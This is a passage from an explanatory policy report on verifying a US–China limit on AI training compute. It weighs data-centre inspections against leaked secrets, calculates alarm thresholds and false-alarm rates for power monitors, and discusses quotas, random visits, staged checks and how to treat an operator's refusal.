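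The plan also gives a violator time at each stage to finish a run or prepare false records. The bargain requires both sides to value warning more than surprise, and a country that expected a short lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to share its plans. Better algorithms could also let a run below the limit produce a model as capable as one from an earlier run above it. An inspection that confirmed full compliance would then offer no reassurance.

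### The case for keeping foreigners out

Some officials object to any international control. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and said it opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran reports in *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A country that believes it is ahead has more secrets to lose than to gain from mutual inspection. If Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, as Bessent says it will, it would be strange to let Chinese inspectors study how American companies connect their chips.

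The objection is stronger because inspections could expose military secrets. Inspectors could learn from chip counts and network plans how quickly a country can put computing power to a new use and which sites its armed forces depend on. They would also see the substations and cooling equipment that an attacker would need to disable. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. A government could demand an inspection just to obtain this information. The Soviet government suspected Western inspectors of similar motives in 1961.

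Chinese leaders talk more about cooperation. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua account that Rediff cites. In July he had called AI development a "symphony of international cooperation". He did not offer or rule out access to a data centre in either remark. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two governments remained divided over AI chips and export controls after the Shenzhen meeting.

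Inspections risk leaking secrets, but refusing all access also does harm, because satellites will still detect new loads and governments will still form suspicions about them. When the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2026, China had no inspection it could use to clear itself, even if it was innocent. Managed access can shield some of the secrets, and a yearly limit on visits can restrict how much a dishonest visitor learns. These measures protect better against abuse of inspections than against leaks, because a single visit to the right building could reveal a great deal.

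### When a visit is worth its cost

A simple rule weighs these costs against the danger. Let p be the probability of a violation, V the value of catching one and C the cost of a visit, including any secrets it exposes. The expected benefit is p × V, so a visit is worthwhile when

p > C ÷ V

Suppose catching a violation is worth 100 units and avoiding a visit is worth 5. Inspectors should then visit when the probability of a violation is above 5%. In the first section's example, an alarm from one test is right about 4% of the time, which is too low to justify a visit. If a second, independent test also raises an alarm, the probability rises to 42%, which clearly justifies one.

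Inspectors do not always find what they are looking for. If they would recognise a real violation with probability d, the rule becomes

p > C ÷ (d × V)

Managed access, which hides unrelated secrets from inspectors, lowers both the cost of an inspection and the chance that it recognises a violation. If it cut the cost from 5 to 2 but let inspectors recognise only 60% of violations, the threshold for inspecting would fall to 2 ÷ (0.6 × 100), or about 3.3%, and the single alarm would be enough to justify an inspection. Managed access can therefore make it reasonable to inspect more often.

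But the two governments would not agree on C. The host bears most of it, because the secrets are its own. If the visiting state bears only 0.3 of the 5 units, it will want a visit whenever the probability exceeds 0.3%. If it gains more from the secrets than it loses by visiting, it will want a visit even when it is sure that the host is innocent. A fair rule has to include both sides' losses, so the visiting state cannot be the only judge of whether the threshold has been met.

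The rule also leaves out deterrence. If every visit requires strong evidence, a violator who can avoid leaving such evidence is safe from inspection. A few visits on weaker evidence may be worthwhile because they make that strategy riskier.

### False alarms at five hundred sites

A small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when many sites are monitored. If 500 data centres each have a monitor with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per day, there will be on average 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 false alarms a day, or about 183 a year. If there is also one real violation a year and the monitor catches it, about one alarm in 184, or 0.5%, is caused by a violation.

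The monitor that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, which raises an alarm when its running product passes 1,000, has roughly this rate if the verifier restarts it every day. Without restarts, the 0.1% would be the maximum chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life, so all 500 sites would produce at most half a false alarm in total, on average. But ordinary work keeps pushing the product down. After a day of ordinary work it would typically be about 10⁻²⁴, and undisguised training would then take 90 minutes to trigger the alarm instead of 10. After a month, it would take about 39 hours.

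A higher threshold is a better solution. If the alarm sounded at 200,000 instead of 1,000, the 500 sites would produce fewer than one false alarm a year even with daily restarts. Undisguised training would trigger the alarm after 20 minutes instead of 10. The change would delay the alarm more for a well-disguised run, because each of its windows adds less.

Both calculations cover only chance fluctuations, not innocent loads with a steady rhythm like training's. If five of the 500 sites ran such loads every day, they could produce about five alarms a day, ten times as many as chance produces at the lower threshold. No threshold would remove these alarms, so someone would have to find out what the sites were doing.

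### Quotas, random visits and votes

A quota on visits limits what inspectors can learn, but it also forces them to choose which alarms to investigate. If one of 184 alarms in a year is a real violation and inspectors can make 20 visits, choosing at random gives them an 11% chance of visiting the right site. As in the 1963 talks, sorting the alarms first raises that chance more than a modest increase in the quota.

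Random visits do not depend on an alarm. They involve no accusation and expose no intelligence source, and an operator cannot avoid them by keeping its power use steady. If inspectors make 20 random visits a year across 500 sites, any one site has only a 4% chance of being inspected that year. But if a violator has split a training run over 20 sites, the chance of visiting at least one of them is about 57%. Power monitoring is least likely to detect this kind of dispersed training, so random visits and alarms complement each other. Inspectors would still have to recognise the violation when they arrived.

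In a council with only two members, the voting rules of the chemical weapons and test ban treaties would each let one side decide. The accused can always prevent a visit if approving it takes both votes, and the accuser can always force one if stopping it takes both votes.

An agreement between the United States and China would therefore need either other members on the council or a trigger that both sides accept in advance. With a written trigger, nobody has to vote on a live accusation, but an operator can study the trigger and stay just below it. Giving each side a few visits to use as it liked, such as three a year, would let it check activity below the trigger without letting it send teams after every alarm.

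### From a question to a visit

The verifier could reduce the number of alarms before anyone travels, instead of choosing among all 184. It would first ask the operator for an explanation, then check it against sealed records, then examine detailed readings from a trusted meter, and only then send inspectors. The table assumes that the explanation clears 60% of innocent alarms, and that the records and the meter each clear 80% of the innocent alarms that remain. It also assumes that a real violator has a 10% chance of getting past the first check and a 20% chance at each of the other two. These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

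| Stage | Innocent alarms left per year | Chance that a real violation is still under suspicion | Chance that a remaining alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 183 | 100% | 0.5% |
| After the explanation | 73 | 90% | 1.2% |
| After the records | 15 | 72% | 4.7% |
| After the meter readings | 3 | 58% | 16% |

Under these assumptions, three or four visits a year would reach the real violation 58% of the time, compared with 11% for 20 visits chosen at random from the alarms. If a visit costs 5 units and always succeeds, as in the earlier example, inspectors should wait for the meter readings, because the 4.7% probability of a violation after the records check is just below the 5% threshold. With managed access and a threshold of 3.3%, they could visit once they have checked the records.

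The meter has to be in place before the alarm, since one installed afterwards could not record the spike. The operator could keep the detailed readings under seal and release them only if a case reached the third stage, which would also keep the timing of its ordinary work confidential.

The whole process must also fit within the time a violation takes. The doubled load could come from 50,000 H100s running at half of peak speed, and how long they would take to commit a violation depends on where the limit is set.

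| Training limit | Time to reach it | Response that could arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 11 hours | Inspectors already on the site |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.6 days | A check of records within a day or two, then an immediate visit |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 46 days | All the stages, at about ten days each |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 15 months | All the stages, with time for a dispute |

A late response to a spike can still expose a violation and lead to penalties, but it may not recover a model that someone has already copied. Agreements with low limits therefore need people or devices inside the data centres from the start. If the limit is high, the parties have time to ask questions about a spike before inspecting.

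### What a refusal should count for

A refusal is stronger evidence of guilt when innocent operators have little reason to refuse, so a verifier should begin with requests that are easy to accept. Suppose that, based on the records, the chance of a violation is 4.7%. The verifier asks to run an automatic check that reveals only "pass" or "fail". If 90% of violators but only 5% of innocent operators would refuse this request, a refusal raises the probability of a violation to 47%.

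Even 47% does not prove that a prohibited run occurred, but penalizing the refusal itself would not require that proof. The draft treaty has a suitable measure for declared sites. If the technical body cannot verify that chips are complying, the operator must switch them off and let monitors confirm that they stay off.

For the doubled load, this would mean shutting down the extra 65 MW until the operator allowed a check. Meters are most reliable when chips are idle, so they are well suited to verifying a shutdown. The shutdown would stop any run in progress without anyone having to prove that there was one. An innocent operator that rented out 50,000 chips at $2 an hour would lose $2.4 million a day, so it would have good reason to open its records.

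The same measure could tempt an accuser to shut down a rival's business with a weak accusation. It should therefore apply only if the alarm still stands after the earlier stages, and the host should be able to end it by accepting managed access. A refusal should count for much less as a reason to use force, because a state that refuses to open a data centre may, like Iraq, have no violation to hide.
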